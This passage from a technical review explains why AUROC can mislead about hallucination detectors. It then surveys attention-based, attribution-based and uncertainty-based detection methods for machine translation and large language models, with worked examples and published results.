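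AUROC alone can't show whether a detector will have acceptable precision, because precision also depends on how common hallucinations are where the detector is used. The endoscopy benchmark paper nevertheless predicts acceptable precision at 80% recall for ReXTrust, a detector that reads hidden states, because its AUROC is above 0.79 for every model tested. Under the normal model, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to a false positive rate of 38% at that recall. Precision would then be 47% if 30% of responses were hallucinations, but 2% if only 1% were.

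Two detectors with the same AUROC can have very different FPRs at 90% recall. Suppose detector A scores 80% of hallucinations above every correct output, while the other 20% have the same score distribution as correct outputs. Detector B scores 80% of correct outputs below every hallucination, while the other 20% have the same score distribution as hallucinations. Each detector correctly ranks 80% of pairs of one hallucination and one correct output, and ranks the remaining 20% by chance, so both have an AUROC of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.90.

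To reach 90% recall, A has to catch half of the hallucinations that look like correct outputs. This means lowering its threshold to the median score of correct outputs, which gives an FPR of 50%. At 90% recall, B's threshold also flags 90% of the correct outputs that resemble hallucinations. These make up 20% of all correct outputs, so B's FPR is 18%. Among 9,900 correct outputs, A raises 4,950 false alarms and B raises 1,782.

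Some hallucinations don't produce the signal A looks for, and B's signal also appears in some correct outputs. A would be the better choice for a user who needs only 80% recall, because it reaches that level with no false alarms, whereas B has an FPR of 16%. Most of A's false alarms come from catching the last few hallucinations.

Milder versions of this occur in practice. In the comparison by Guerreiro and colleagues, the external model CometKiwi and their best attention-based detector had almost equal AUROCs, 0.870 and 0.872, but FPRs of 54% and 48% at 90% recall. Both rates are well above the 38% that the normal model predicts. The detector with the higher AUROC can even do worse at high recall. In *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022), a measure of how much the source contributes to a translation had a higher AUROC than average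 token log-probability, 0.849 against 0.830, but lower precision at 90% recall, 12.5% against 13.9%.

### Which correct outputs are in the test

FPR depends on which correct outputs a test contains, though not on how many. For example, a detector may never flag short, routine translations but often flag free translations of idioms. A test made up mostly of idioms would then give a much higher FPR than a test on everyday text, even with the same detector and threshold.

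Guerreiro et al. and Dale et al. both used a dataset of 3,415 translations that earlier researchers had selected from a pool of 1.8 million because at least one of ten methods flagged a possible problem. Annotators judged 323 to be hallucinations, 1,044 to contain lesser errors and the rest to be correct. Because even the correct translations had been flagged, the measured FPR is probably higher than it would be on ordinary traffic. A third of the translations counted as "not hallucinated" contain lesser errors, and a user might welcome a flag on some of those.

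The selection also raises the base rate of hallucinations to 9.5%, so flagging every translation would give a precision of 9.5%. The 12.5% and 13.9% that Dale and colleagues measured are only slightly better. Precision could be far lower in ordinary translation traffic, where hallucinations are much rarer, unless the FPR there is low enough to offset this.

The false positive rate could be low enough for a detector to be usable. In one analysis, Guerreiro and colleagues fixed it at about 1% on ordinary translations by setting the threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores for 100,000 translations from a clean held-out set.

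Most real traffic mixes easy and hard cases. Suppose 95% of correct outputs are easy, with an FPR of 1%, and 5% are hard, with an FPR of 48%. The overall FPR is then 3.4%, and the hard cases account for 72% of the false alarms. If 1% of outputs are hallucinations and the detector catches 90% of them, precision would be 21%, compared with about 2% in a test on hard cases alone and 48% in a test on easy cases alone.

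*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* found that three of its detectors flagged hard harmless cases more often than ordinary ones. It concludes that a precision figure means little without a description of the harmless cases used to calculate it.

Correct outputs may also become harder to recognise over time. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger tested LLMs on genuine citations to papers from 2021 to 2023 and to papers from 2024 and 2025, many of the latter too recent for the models to have seen in training. GPT-5.1's FPR rose from 41% on the older papers to 76% on the newer ones, and Llama 4 Maverick's rose from 15% to 76%. These models tended to treat unfamiliar papers as fabricated. Claude Opus 4.7 stayed at 7% on both sets. It may have been better at recognising the limits of its knowledge, or its more recent training data may have included the newer papers.

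Correct text that repeats someone else's error can also be hard to classify. Lin and colleagues inspected peer reviews that their detector had flagged and found that some false alarms came from reviewers quoting exaggerated claims in the paper under review. The quotations were accurate, but the detector treated the exaggeration as the reviewer's own. Of 200 flagged cases that they inspected, experts confirmed 11 as hallucinations, a precision of 5.5%.

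## Loss of contact with the source: attention-based detection in machine translation

Machine translation should be where internal detectors work best, because every output has a source text that ought to support it. Most of the research dates from 2021 to 2023 and concerns small, now outdated models built only for translation. The model behind the main results has only about 77 million parameters, but it still offers an unusually clear test because researchers released it with translations in which professional translators had labelled the hallucinations.

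### Detached and oscillatory hallucinations

Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, described two prominent kinds of hallucination, detached and oscillatory. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022), in *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, found that many detached translations still reflect part of the source, so they divided them by severity:

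- A fully detached hallucination is fluent text with no connection to the source. One German sentence invited guests to go up to their rooms, open the windows and enjoy the view. The model translated it as "The staff were very friendly and helpful."
- A strongly detached hallucination keeps a little of the source. A complaint that bus and underground tickets are too expensive in Stockholm became a statement that the hotel is in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station.
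- An oscillatory hallucination wrongly repeats words or phrases. For a sentence defining the term "aporia", the model wrote "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia."

A mistranslated name or missing clause does not count as a hallucination in this scheme, because the model was still translating the source.

The translators found 294 hallucinations among the 3,415 German–English translations in the dataset: 118 fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory. Dale and colleagues count 323 in the same dataset, apparently because they include 29 translations that the original study classed as lesser errors.

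The labels are more reliable for some types of hallucination than for others. Two translators annotated the same 400 translations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.89 for full detachment and 0.86 for oscillation, but only 0.45 for strong detachment. The 118 fully detached translations also contain only 44 different sentences, so that group is less varied than its size suggests.

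### How the optimal-transport detectors work

Earlier attention-based detectors looked for one pattern, in which the model gives most of its attention to the token that marks the end of the source sentence. That token carries little information about the content, so a model that concentrates on it might be ignoring the source. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins tested two detectors of this pattern. Attn-to-EOS measures the share of attention that goes to the end token. Attn-ign-SRC measures the share of source words that receive a total attention below 0.2 over the whole translation.

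Almost all the translations that Attn-to-EOS flagged were correct, which contradicts the premise that correct translations lack the attention pattern it detects. Attn-ign-SRC worked better, but partly because it also responded to other patterns, such as attention concentrated on punctuation.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore measured how far a translation's attention departs from normal, rather than looking for a particular pattern. They used optimal transport, a mathematical theory of the most efficient way to rearrange one distribution into another.

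The detectors start from the source attention mass, which is the average attention that each source word receives over the whole translation. Suppose the source has four words and the translation has two tokens. The model gives the source words attention weights of 0.8, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.05 while generating the first token, and 0.6, 0.1, 0.15 and 0.15 while generating the second. The source attention mass is then (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1).

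Wass-to-Unif compares this with an even spread. It treats all moves between words as equally costly, so the score is the amount of weight that has to move to make the distribution even. For *n* source words with attention mass *π<sub>j</sub>*, this is

Wass-to-Unif = ½ Σ |*π<sub>j</sub>* − 1/*n*|

An even spread over four words gives each 0.25. In the example, the first word has 0.45 more than this and each of the others has 0.15 less, so the score is 0.45. A translation with an attention mass of (0.3, 0.25, 0.25, 0.2) scores only 0.05.

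Averaging over the translation discards the order in which the model attended to the words. A model that copies the source word for word attends to each word in turn, so the attention mass is nearly even and the score is low. Guerreiro and colleagues found that their combined detector missed such copies, although a simple text comparison would catch them.

An even spread is also an arbitrary standard, since good translations may have uneven attention too. Wass-to-Data replaces it with examples of the model's own good translations:

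1. The builders collect 250,000 translations that COMET, the quality metric described earlier, rates highly, and store the source attention mass of each.
2. For a new translation, the detector keeps the stored examples whose translations are within 10% of its length. If more than 1,000 remain, it draws 1,000 at random.
3. It computes the Wasserstein-1 distance between the new attention mass and each example.
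4. The score is the mean of the four smallest distances.

Unlike Wass-to-Unif, the Wasserstein-1 distance depends on how far the weight has to move. Changing (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) into (0.1, 0.7, 0.1, 0.1) moves 0.6 of the weight by one position, giving a distance of 0.6. Changing it into (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.7) moves the same weight by three positions, giving a distance of 1.8. The score uses only the four smallest distances, so a good translation with an unusual pattern can pass if it resembles a few of the stored examples.

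The length filter matters more than the quality filter. Removing the length filter raised the FPR at 90% recall from 48% to 57%, while removing the quality filter raised it only to 50%. The human ratings behind COMET therefore contribute little to the result, and a builder could do almost as well with translations that haven't been filtered for quality.

The final detector, Wass-Combo, is the two-stage version mentioned earlier. If the Wass-to-Unif score exceeds the 99.9th percentile for good translations, the detector uses that score, rescaled to be comparable with Wass-to-Data. Otherwise, it uses Wass-to-Data. This setting was the best of four the researchers compared on the annotated test data, which may make the result look slightly better than it should, but the highest FPR among the four was only 51%.

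### Results by type of hallucination

Guerreiro and colleagues compared their detectors with Attn-ign-SRC, Seq-Logprob (the average token log-probability), and the external models CometKiwi and LaBSE. The columns for single types show the FPR when the threshold catches 90% of that type.

| Detector | AUROC, all types | FPR, all types | FPR, fully detached | FPR, oscillatory | FPR, strongly detached |
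|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attn-ign-SRC | 0.794 | 72.8% | 8.5% | 81.2% | 76.7% |
| Seq-Logprob | 0.834 | 59.0% | 4.6% | 73.0% | 65.4% |
| Wass-to-Unif | 0.804 | 72.2% | 3.3% | 78.8% | 88.3% |
| Wass-to-Data | 0.842 | 48.2% | 36.6% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
| Wass-Combo | 0.872 | 47.6% | 3.6% | 41.4% | 64.6% |
| CometKiwi (external) | 0.870 | 53.6% | 33.7% | 23.8% | 43.0% |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.917 | 26.9% | 0.5% | 50.3% | 28.9% |

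Wass-Combo is the best internal detector overall, and its result for fully detached hallucinations is good enough for practical use in many settings. Its high overall FPR comes from the other two types, which it recognises poorly. To catch 90% of the 294 hallucinations, it must catch 265. Even if it caught all 118 fully detached ones, it would still need 147 of the remaining 176, or 84%. A threshold low enough to catch that many also flags almost half of the translations that are not hallucinations.

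AUROC hides this problem because it averages over the types. Wass-Combo's AUROC is 0.966 for fully detached hallucinations, 0.857 for oscillatory ones and 0.789 for strongly detached ones. Their average, weighted by the number of each type, is 0.88, close to the overall figure. Fully detached hallucinations are easy to detect, so they raise the overall AUROC, but they do little to reduce the FPR at 90% recall, which is about ten percentage points higher than the normal model predicts.

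The scores of strongly detached hallucinations help explain the gap. Some score as high on Wass-Combo as most fully detached hallucinations, while others score like ordinary translations. Dale and colleagues found a similar split in Seq-Logprob scores, which form two peaks for these hallucinations, one near the fully detached hallucinations and one near lesser errors. Annotators also agreed least on this type, so some apparent detector errors may reflect uncertain labels.

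Oscillatory hallucinations vary in severity too. Most of those that Wass-Combo missed at a stricter threshold contained only mild repetition, such as "Everywhere flexible and unmistakable in design and design." A rule designed to find severe repetition also failed to flag more than 90% of the missed cases.

Guerreiro and colleagues acknowledge that the high FPRs suggest "there is still a significant performance margin to reduce in future research". Wass-Combo's FPR is 11 points below Seq-Logprob's, but LaBSE's is another 21 points lower. On the 3,121 translations that were not hallucinations, Wass-Combo would raise about 1,480 false alarms and LaBSE about 840. Only 15% of the translations Wass-Combo flagged would be hallucinations, compared with 8.6% if it flagged every translation.

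Tests on two other language pairs support the division by type. They covered 7,000 Romanian–English and 7,000 Nepali–English translations that annotators had scored for quality from 1 to 100. A translation counted as a hallucination if at least two of three annotators gave it a 1. Almost all of the 237 Romanian hallucinations were fully detached, and Wass-Combo caught 90% of them at an FPR of 0.46%. At that rate, about 87% of its flags would be correct. Almost all of the 30 Nepali hallucinations were oscillatory, and the FPR was 48.5%.

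Seq-Logprob had an AUROC of only 0.26 on the Nepali translations, so it usually rated hallucinations as less suspicious than other output. A likely reason is that repeated text is easy to predict, which makes the model more confident with each repetition. This is another case of the sign problem, because assuming that low confidence signals an error would have been wrong for this language pair.

### How the choice of test translations affects the false positive rate

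Guerreiro, Voita and Martins started with about 1.3 million translations of sentences that the model had not seen in training. For each detection method, they took the 250 translations with the worst scores and another 250 at random from the worst-scoring 0.4% (about 5,000 translations).

Such a test probably overstates the FPR on ordinary text, for the reasons given in the earlier section. The effect may be especially large for attention-based detectors, because Attn-to-EOS was one of the methods used to select the data. It may have added as many as 500 translations, nearly all of them correct and all with unusual attention. Attention-based detectors will tend to flag these, even though such translations may be rare in ordinary use.

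The selection may also bias the comparison in favour of the newer detectors. The dataset includes the worst false alarms of Seq-Logprob and Attn-ign-SRC, which helped select it, but not those that Wass-Combo or LaBSE would have picked from the 1.3 million translations. Recall is uncertain too, because the dataset excludes any hallucination that no selection method ranked among its worst translations. The 90% recall therefore applies only to hallucinations that at least one method had flagged.

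At the fixed 99th-percentile threshold described earlier, which flags about 1% of clean translations, Wass-Combo detected most fully detached hallucinations but missed many milder ones.

Flagging even 1% of translations may produce too many false alarms. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins cite hallucination rates of 0.2% to 2% from earlier work and expected their own rate to be near the lower end. If 0.2% of translations are hallucinations and the detector flags 1%, at most one flag in five can be correct, even if the detector catches every hallucination.

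Some of those false alarms would still be useful, because they would catch translations that are bad without being hallucinations. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins took 200 translations that Seq-Logprob had flagged and found that only 33% were correct. They then had the translation model produce ten alternatives for each and used a quality model to choose the best. This raised the share of correct translations to 85%, and almost all of the translations that were already correct stayed correct. When a system responds to a flag by translating again, a false alarm mostly just adds computation.

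### Measuring the source's contribution

Attention weights are an imperfect record of influence, so *attribution* methods try to estimate directly how much each source word affects the translation. *Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) introduced one such method, ALTI+, which divides each layer's output into contributions from the individual input tokens and combines these across layers. For each token of the translation, ALTI+ estimates how much came from the source and how much from the part of the translation already written. In the paper's experiments, the source's contribution fell sharply when inserting an unknown-word token into the translation provoked hallucinations.

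Dale and colleagues used the average source contribution as a detector, which they call ALTI, and tested it on natural hallucinations. It needs neither labels nor a reference set. The table gives its precision at 90% recall on the German–English dataset:

| Detector | Precision, all hallucinations | Precision, fully detached only |
|---|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 13.9% | 31.0% |
| ALTI | 12.5% | 67.4% |
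| LaBSE (external) | 25.9% | 70.3% |

ALTI more than doubles the precision of Seq-Logprob on fully detached hallucinations and nearly matches LaBSE, but it has no such advantage on hallucinations as a whole. Dale and colleagues suggest this may be because ALTI averages source contributions across tokens, and a partly hallucinated translation also contains tokens with a normal contribution. In the comparison by Guerreiro and colleagues, at 90% recall, ALTI+ had a false positive rate of 2% for fully detached hallucinations and 89% for strongly detached ones.

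Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, questioned whether a low source contribution is the right sign of hallucination. They damaged English source sentences with misspellings, stray capital letters or an inserted word, and compared the Chinese translations of the damaged and intact versions. An automatic rule classed the translation of a damaged sentence as a hallucination if it shared almost no wording with the translation of the intact one. The source's total contribution was slightly higher in these hallucinations than in normal translations.

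The contribution was also unusual because it came mostly from a few source words, especially those near the beginning, and hardly changed from one token of the translation to the next. In a normal translation, different source words become important as the model works through the sentence.

Xu and colleagues turned these two patterns into features for a classifier with fewer than 400 parameters. They trained it on about 1,000 translations that the rule had labelled and tested it on 831 translations with human labels. They computed the features using layerwise relevance propagation, which traces the translation model's output back through its layers. A second version of the classifier used the same features computed from attention weights.

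| Classifier | AUROC, German–English | AUROC, English–Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution | 0.914 | 0.965 |
| Attribution, without the features for change over time | 0.766 | 0.800 |
| Attention weights | 0.701 | 0.686 |
| Model's translation probability | 0.377 | 0.498 |

Much of the classifier's success thus comes from how the contributions change over the course of the translation. Wass-to-Unif and Wass-to-Data can't use this information because they average the attention over all output tokens. The attention-based classifier had access to it and still performed much worse, so averaging is not the only weakness of attention-based detection.

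At its default threshold, the attribution classifier caught 86% of the English–Chinese hallucinations at an FPR of about 5%, and 76% of the German–English ones at about 9%, as calculated from the published precision and recall. These FPRs are much lower than those in the earlier tests, but the task was easier because Xu and colleagues counted only translations with large unrelated segments as hallucinations and treated those with a few unfaithful phrases as negatives.

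In a further test on 10,000 ordinary news sentences, 9 of the 20 translations that the classifier rated most suspicious were hallucinations. Even a user who checked only this top 0.2% of the output would find more false alarms than hallucinations, though this is still far better than checking at random. Few of the other studies tested their detectors on text not selected for likely errors.

The model's own probability performed poorly in Xu and colleagues' tests, but Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found it was the best of the simple detectors. Both studies included German–English translation, but Xu and colleagues tested on European Union legislation, using a model trained mainly on other kinds of text. They found that the model gave low probabilities to faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities to hallucinations made up of common words. The probability may therefore reflect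 how familiar the wording is as well as whether the translation is right.

### A test on eighteen translation directions

All of these results come from a few language pairs. *HalOmi* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2023) tested the detectors on 18 translation directions, including some with little training data, such as to and from Kashmiri, Manipuri and Yoruba. The translations came from a 600-million-parameter version of NLLB-200, a multilingual translation model. The dataset contains 2,865 examples, according to *OTTAWA* (2024), a method that uses optimal transport to align source and translated words. For pairs of translations that differ in severity of hallucination, *HalOmi* measures how often a detector gives the more severe one the more suspicious score. This generalises AUROC to several levels of severity.

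| Detector | Average score on hallucinations |
|---|---|
| Seq-Logprob | 0.79 |
| LaBSE (external) | 0.78 |
| ALTI | 0.74 |
| Attention-based optimal transport | 0.53 |

The attention-based detector had been the best internal detector on German–English but was close to chance here. *HalOmi* had to reimplement it because the original code was not available to the team. On the German–English dataset, the reimplemented Wass-to-Unif matched the published AUROC and Wass-Combo came within about two points, so a coding error is unlikely to explain the near-chance result.

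A more plausible cause lies in the attention weights. In NLLB-200, most attention heads normally put about 75% of their weight on the end-of-sentence token, whatever the quality of the translation. That token's hidden state is about ten times smaller than those of other tokens, so the large weight probably has little effect on the output. But removing the token from the calculation barely helped, raising the score of Wass-to-Unif from 0.49 to 0.55 and slightly lowering that of Wass-Combo.

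The test may also have been harder for this detector. NLLB-200 was not allowed to repeat any four-token sequence, which would have suppressed many oscillatory hallucinations, the type on which Wass-Combo had the largest advantage over other internal detectors. *HalOmi* also counts one or two invented words as a mild hallucination. But Seq-Logprob, which also needs no labels, reached 0.79 on the same translations, so the token probabilities contained evidence of hallucination that the attention-based score did not capture.

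Attention was more informative about omissions, where a translation leaves out part of the source, and Wass-Combo scored 0.71 on these. This is plausibly because a source word that the model never translates may receive little attention, while an invented word has no matching source word whose attention could be checked.

Examples from *HalOmi* show how correct translations set off false alarms. "Kemet." is correct when left unchanged in Spanish, but its average log-probability (Seq-Logprob) was −2.76, equivalent to a typical token probability of about 6%, probably because the text is short and the word is rare. Another Spanish translation added "of Representatives" to "Speaker of the House", which annotators marked as a hallucination. Its Seq-Logprob was −0.39, or about 68% per token, so no threshold can flag this translation without also flagging "Kemet." The hallucination label is debatable,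 since the added words give the chamber its usual name.

*HalOmi* also helps explain why studies disagree about source contribution. On hallucinations that the researchers provoked by weakening the model's cross-attention, ALTI scored 0.83 and Seq-Logprob 0.72. On natural hallucinations, ALTI scored 0.74 and Seq-Logprob 0.79. ALTI measures the influence of the source, and weakening the cross-attention reduces that influence directly, so a test on provoked hallucinations can make such a detector look better than it is.

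Most external models became much less accurate for languages with little training data, while internal detectors lost less accuracy. The main exception was BLASER 2.0-QE, an external model that covers many languages and estimates how similar a source and its translation are in meaning. It matched the best detectors on well-resourced languages and beat them on the others.

### Translation by large language models

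LLMs have changed both the translation errors and the signals available for detecting them. Most LLMs have no separate cross-attention. The source is part of the prompt, so the same attention heads cover the instructions, any example translations, the source and the translation so far. A detector has to pick out the attention weights on the source, and it needs a new baseline for what a typical attention distribution looks like.

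LLMs also hallucinate differently. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (2026) cites an earlier study of 100 translation directions in which most LLM hallucinations were translations into the wrong language, unrequested additions or failures to translate at all. An attention-based detector could easily miss a translation into the wrong language, because the model may follow the source closely while writing it, but a simple language identifier would catch the error.

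*Analyzing Context Contributions in LLM-based Machine Translation* (2024) found that low source contributions were associated with hallucinations in Tower, an LLM specialised for translation, but not in Llama 2, a general-purpose model. Anyone using ALTI on a new LLM would therefore need some labelled hallucinations to check whether it works.

More recent work often relies on external models. *Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a detector based on BLASER 2.0-QE as the state of the art. The paper uses this detector to flag translations that score above a fixed threshold, then trains the LLM to avoid them. A false alarm could therefore train the model to avoid a good translation.

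*Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) instead tests whether LLMs can identify which of two translations contains a hallucination. One of the two always does, so the test measures ranking and cannot show how often an LLM would flag a correct translation shown by itself.

Internal signals still have a supporting role. *Fact over Fiction* (2026), a study of Sinhala–English translation, combines the model's confidence with an external language model trained to mark hallucinated words, using artificial errors such as swapped names, altered numbers and changed meanings. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins had tested an earlier detector trained on artificial errors and found that most of the translations it flagged were correct, partly because its training examples were not much like natural hallucinations. A wider range of errors may reduce that problem,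 but this has to be tested on natural translations.

Outside translation, *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) studies tokens that attract a large share of the attention, as the end-of-sentence token did in NLLB-200. It finds that the hallucination signal is strongest when such a token has a large vector as well as a large attention weight, and so has a real effect on the output. The optimal-transport detectors used only the weights, so they could not distinguish these tokens from ones that attract attention but have little effect.

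## Uncertainty: scores from confidence, sampled answers and the geometry of hidden states

An LLM that answers from memory has no source text, so a detector can't check whether the model is using one. Most label-free detectors for LLMs look for signs of uncertainty instead.

### Certain but wrong, unsure but right

As the example of Riyadh and Jeddah showed, uncertainty and error do not always occur together. A model that has learned a common myth, such as that swallowed chewing gum stays in the stomach for seven years, may repeat it with high confidence. Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, acknowledge that if a model has learned from incorrect data, its errors may have the same entropy as its correct answers, in which case no test based on entropy can tell them apart.

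A model can also get a high uncertainty score when its answer is correct. Asked when the Second World War ended in Europe, it might begin with "On", "In", "May" or "The", each with probability 0.25, and give 8 May 1945 every time. The entropy of that first token is ln 4, or 1.39, the same as if the model had split its probability equally between four different dates. A detector that uses only this entropy can't distinguish uncertainty about the wording from uncertainty about the fact.

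The scores below differ mainly in how they deal with wording. None has a general remedy for confident falsehoods.

### Average token probability

The simplest score is the average token log-probability, the same measure as Seq-Logprob in translation:

mean log-probability = (1/*T*) Σ log *p<sub>t</sub>*

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that the model gave to token *t*. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean log-probability is −0.34. Many papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the negative of this mean, here 1.41. Both measures rank answers identically, and neither requires another pass through the model.

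Averaging keeps long answers from looking suspicious just for their length, but it also dilutes errors. Suppose a 50-token answer contains an invented name, which is one token with probability 0.05, and the other 49 tokens each have probability 0.95. The mean log-probability is −0.11, so this answer scores as more confident than the three-token one.

### Comparing several answers

Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced in 2023, tries to remove the effect of wording. The model answers the same question several times, with some randomness in its choice of tokens. A second model then groups the answers by meaning, and the detector computes the entropy over the groups:

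semantic entropy = −Σ *p*(*c*) log *p*(*c*)

In the simplest version, *p*(*c*) is the share of answers with meaning *c*. If the model gives the date 8 May 1945 in four different phrasings and 2 September 1945 once, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2, and the entropy is 0.50. Treating all five phrasings as different answers would give 1.61. But if all five answers repeat the chewing-gum myth, the semantic entropy is zero.

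Semantic entropy requires one generation per sampled answer, plus comparisons of the answers' meanings. A second model usually makes those comparisons, so the method is not purely internal.

EigenScore, which Chen and colleagues proposed in *INSIDE* (2024), compares the answers through the generating model's own hidden states. It takes one hidden-state vector from each of *K* sampled answers and builds a *K* × *K* matrix of the covariances between them. The score is the average logarithm of the matrix's eigenvalues *λ<sub>i</sub>*, after adding a small constant *α* so that the logarithm exists even when an eigenvalue is zero:

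EigenScore = (1/*K*) Σ log(*λ<sub>i</sub>* + *α*)

Suppose there are two answers whose vectors each have a variance of 1, and *α* is 0.001. If the answers are nearly identical, with a covariance of 0.99, the eigenvalues are 1.99 and 0.01 and the score is −1.91. If the answers differ more, with a covariance of 0.2, the eigenvalues are 1.2 and 0.8 and the score is −0.02. A higher score means the answers vary more, so a hallucination is more likely. EigenScore doesn't need a second model, but it still needs *K* generations and access to hidden states.

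Sampling extra answers does not always improve detection. Villani and colleagues tested EigenScore and semantic entropy on eight question-answering datasets. With Llama-3 8B Instruct, the average AUROC was 0.653 for EigenScore, 0.637 for semantic entropy and 0.660 for perplexity, which needs only one answer. EigenScore beat perplexity on three of the eight datasets.

### Distance from other tokens

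Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) borrow two scores from image classification in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*. An image classifier trained only on cats and dogs must still choose one of them when given a picture of a horse. Out-of-distribution detection is meant to catch such forced guesses. Liu and colleagues treat each step of text generation as a classification in which every token in the vocabulary is a class.

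The model's last layer holds a weight vector *w* for each token. Multiplying it with the final hidden state *z*, and adding a constant in some models, gives the token's *logit*, the score that the model converts into a probability. The NCI score measures how closely the hidden state points towards the weight vector of the most likely token:

NCI = cos(*w*, *z* − *μ*) × ‖*w*‖

In the original image-classification method, *μ* is the average hidden state over the training data. Outsiders rarely have an LLM's training data, so Liu and colleagues instead use the point where all tokens' logits are as close to equal as possible. In Llama-3.2-3B that point is zero, so NCI is the top token's logit divided by the norm of the hidden state.

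The other score, fDBD, measures how far the hidden state would have to move before a different token became the most likely. For an alternative token with weight vector *w′*, and without added constants, the distance is approximately

distance = (*w* − *w′*) · *z* / ‖*w* − *w′*‖

The detector divides this by the length of *z* − *μ* and averages it over the alternatives. For both scores, it then averages over all tokens of the answer and flags answers with low values.

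In a two-dimensional example, suppose the hidden state is (3, 4), with length 5, and the weight vectors are (1, 2) for "Riyadh" and (2, 1) for "Jeddah". The logits are then 11 and 10, so NCI is 11/5 = 2.2. The distance to the boundary with "Jeddah" is 1/√2 = 0.71, which becomes 0.14 when divided by the length. If the hidden state were (0, 5) instead, the logits would be 10 and 5, NCI would be 2.0 and the scaled distance would be 0.71. The model is slightly more certain in the first case according to NCI, but much more certain in the second according to fDBD, which uses the scaled distance.

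Liu and colleagues developed the scores on CSQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about common sense. Llama-3.2-3B Instruct wrote out its reasoning and then chose an option, and any wrong choice counted as a hallucination. The AUROC was 0.632 for perplexity, 0.661 for NCI and 0.692 for fDBD. Estimating *μ* from the CSQA training questions, rather than using the label-free substitute, lowered NCI's AUROC to 0.628.

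The 0.692 depends on a setting they tuned with labels. They averaged distances over only the *k* most likely alternatives, since distances to irrelevant tokens carry little information, and chose *k* = 1,000 because it gave the best AUROC. Using the whole vocabulary, which requires no tuning, gave 0.682, so the labels added only about 0.01.

The main results add GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, AQuA, a set of multiple-choice algebra questions, and a second model, Qwen-2.5-7B Instruct. The table shows AUROC, with semantic entropy based on three sampled answers:

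| Score | Llama: CSQA | Llama: GSM8K | Llama: AQuA | Qwen: CSQA | Qwen: GSM8K | Qwen: AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.606 | 0.644 | 0.647 | 0.591 | 0.668 | 0.696 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD, whole vocabulary | 0.682 | 0.756 | 0.758 | 0.715 | 0.772 | 0.771 |
| fDBD, tuned *k* | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

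The gains over perplexity range from about 2 to 11 points. AQuA has only 254 questions, so AUROC scores on it have a standard error of roughly 3 points, and the smaller differences may be noise. On the larger Qwen-3-32B, fDBD beat perplexity on all three datasets, but NCI scored slightly below perplexity on GSM8K.

Semantic entropy did worse than perplexity in every column. Liu and colleagues suggest that comparing several answers is hard in reasoning tasks because correct solutions can reach the answer in many ways. Three samples may also be too few, but increasing the number to ten for SelfCheckGPT, which also compares answers, raised its AUROC on AQuA only from 0.660 to 0.665.

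NCI and fDBD use a single answer and add little computation. Llama took 31.9 milliseconds per token without a detector, 32.5 with NCI and 32.7 with fDBD. Both also beat perplexity on TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.682 and 0.678 against 0.638. Liu and colleagues warn that this advantage can shrink on datasets such as TriviaQA, where answers often have only a few tokens.

### Spilled energy

Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026), in *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, compare the logits at two consecutive steps. They treat the LLM as an energy-based model, which gives every possible text a number called its energy, with lower energies for more likely texts. On this view, the logit of "Riyadh" describes the weight of the text up to and including that word. At the next step, the logits of all possible continuations, added together after exponentiation, should describe the same weight, because every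 continuation contains that text. Spilled energy is the gap between the two:

spilled energy = log Σ exp(next-step logits) − logit of the chosen token

Minut and colleagues write the definition in two forms with opposite signs. The form above fits their finding that wrong answers have higher values.

A token's log-probability is its logit minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials at the same step. Spilled energy therefore equals the token's negative log-probability plus the change in that logarithm from one step to the next. If "Riyadh" has probability 0.6 and the logarithm rises from 12.5 to 12.8, the spilled energy is 0.51 + 0.3 = 0.81. If the model instead draws "Jeddah", with probability 0.3, and the logarithm rises from 12.5 to 14, the spilled energy is 1.20 + 1.5 = 2.70.

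The theory doesn't establish that a gap signals an error, so only experiments can show whether spilled energy detects errors. Adding 3 to every logit at the next step would leave all the probabilities unchanged but raise the spilled energy by 3, so even a model that predicted text perfectly could have a large gap. *Semantic Energy* (2025), which proposes a different score based on logits, similarly notes that training does not fix the scale of the logits, so they resemble energies only because of indirect constraints, such as how training initialises and regularises the network.

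Minut and colleagues count any error as a hallucination, including biased output and failures of common sense. Their main comparison covers nine benchmarks, and the table shows the average AUROC. They trained the probes on one benchmark and tested them on others.

| Model | Logit alone | Trained probes, other benchmarks | Spilled energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B Instruct | 0.546 | 0.642 | 0.732 |
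| Llama-3 8B | 0.569 | 0.628 | 0.687 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 0.634 | 0.656 | 0.775 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.495 | 0.621 | 0.739 |

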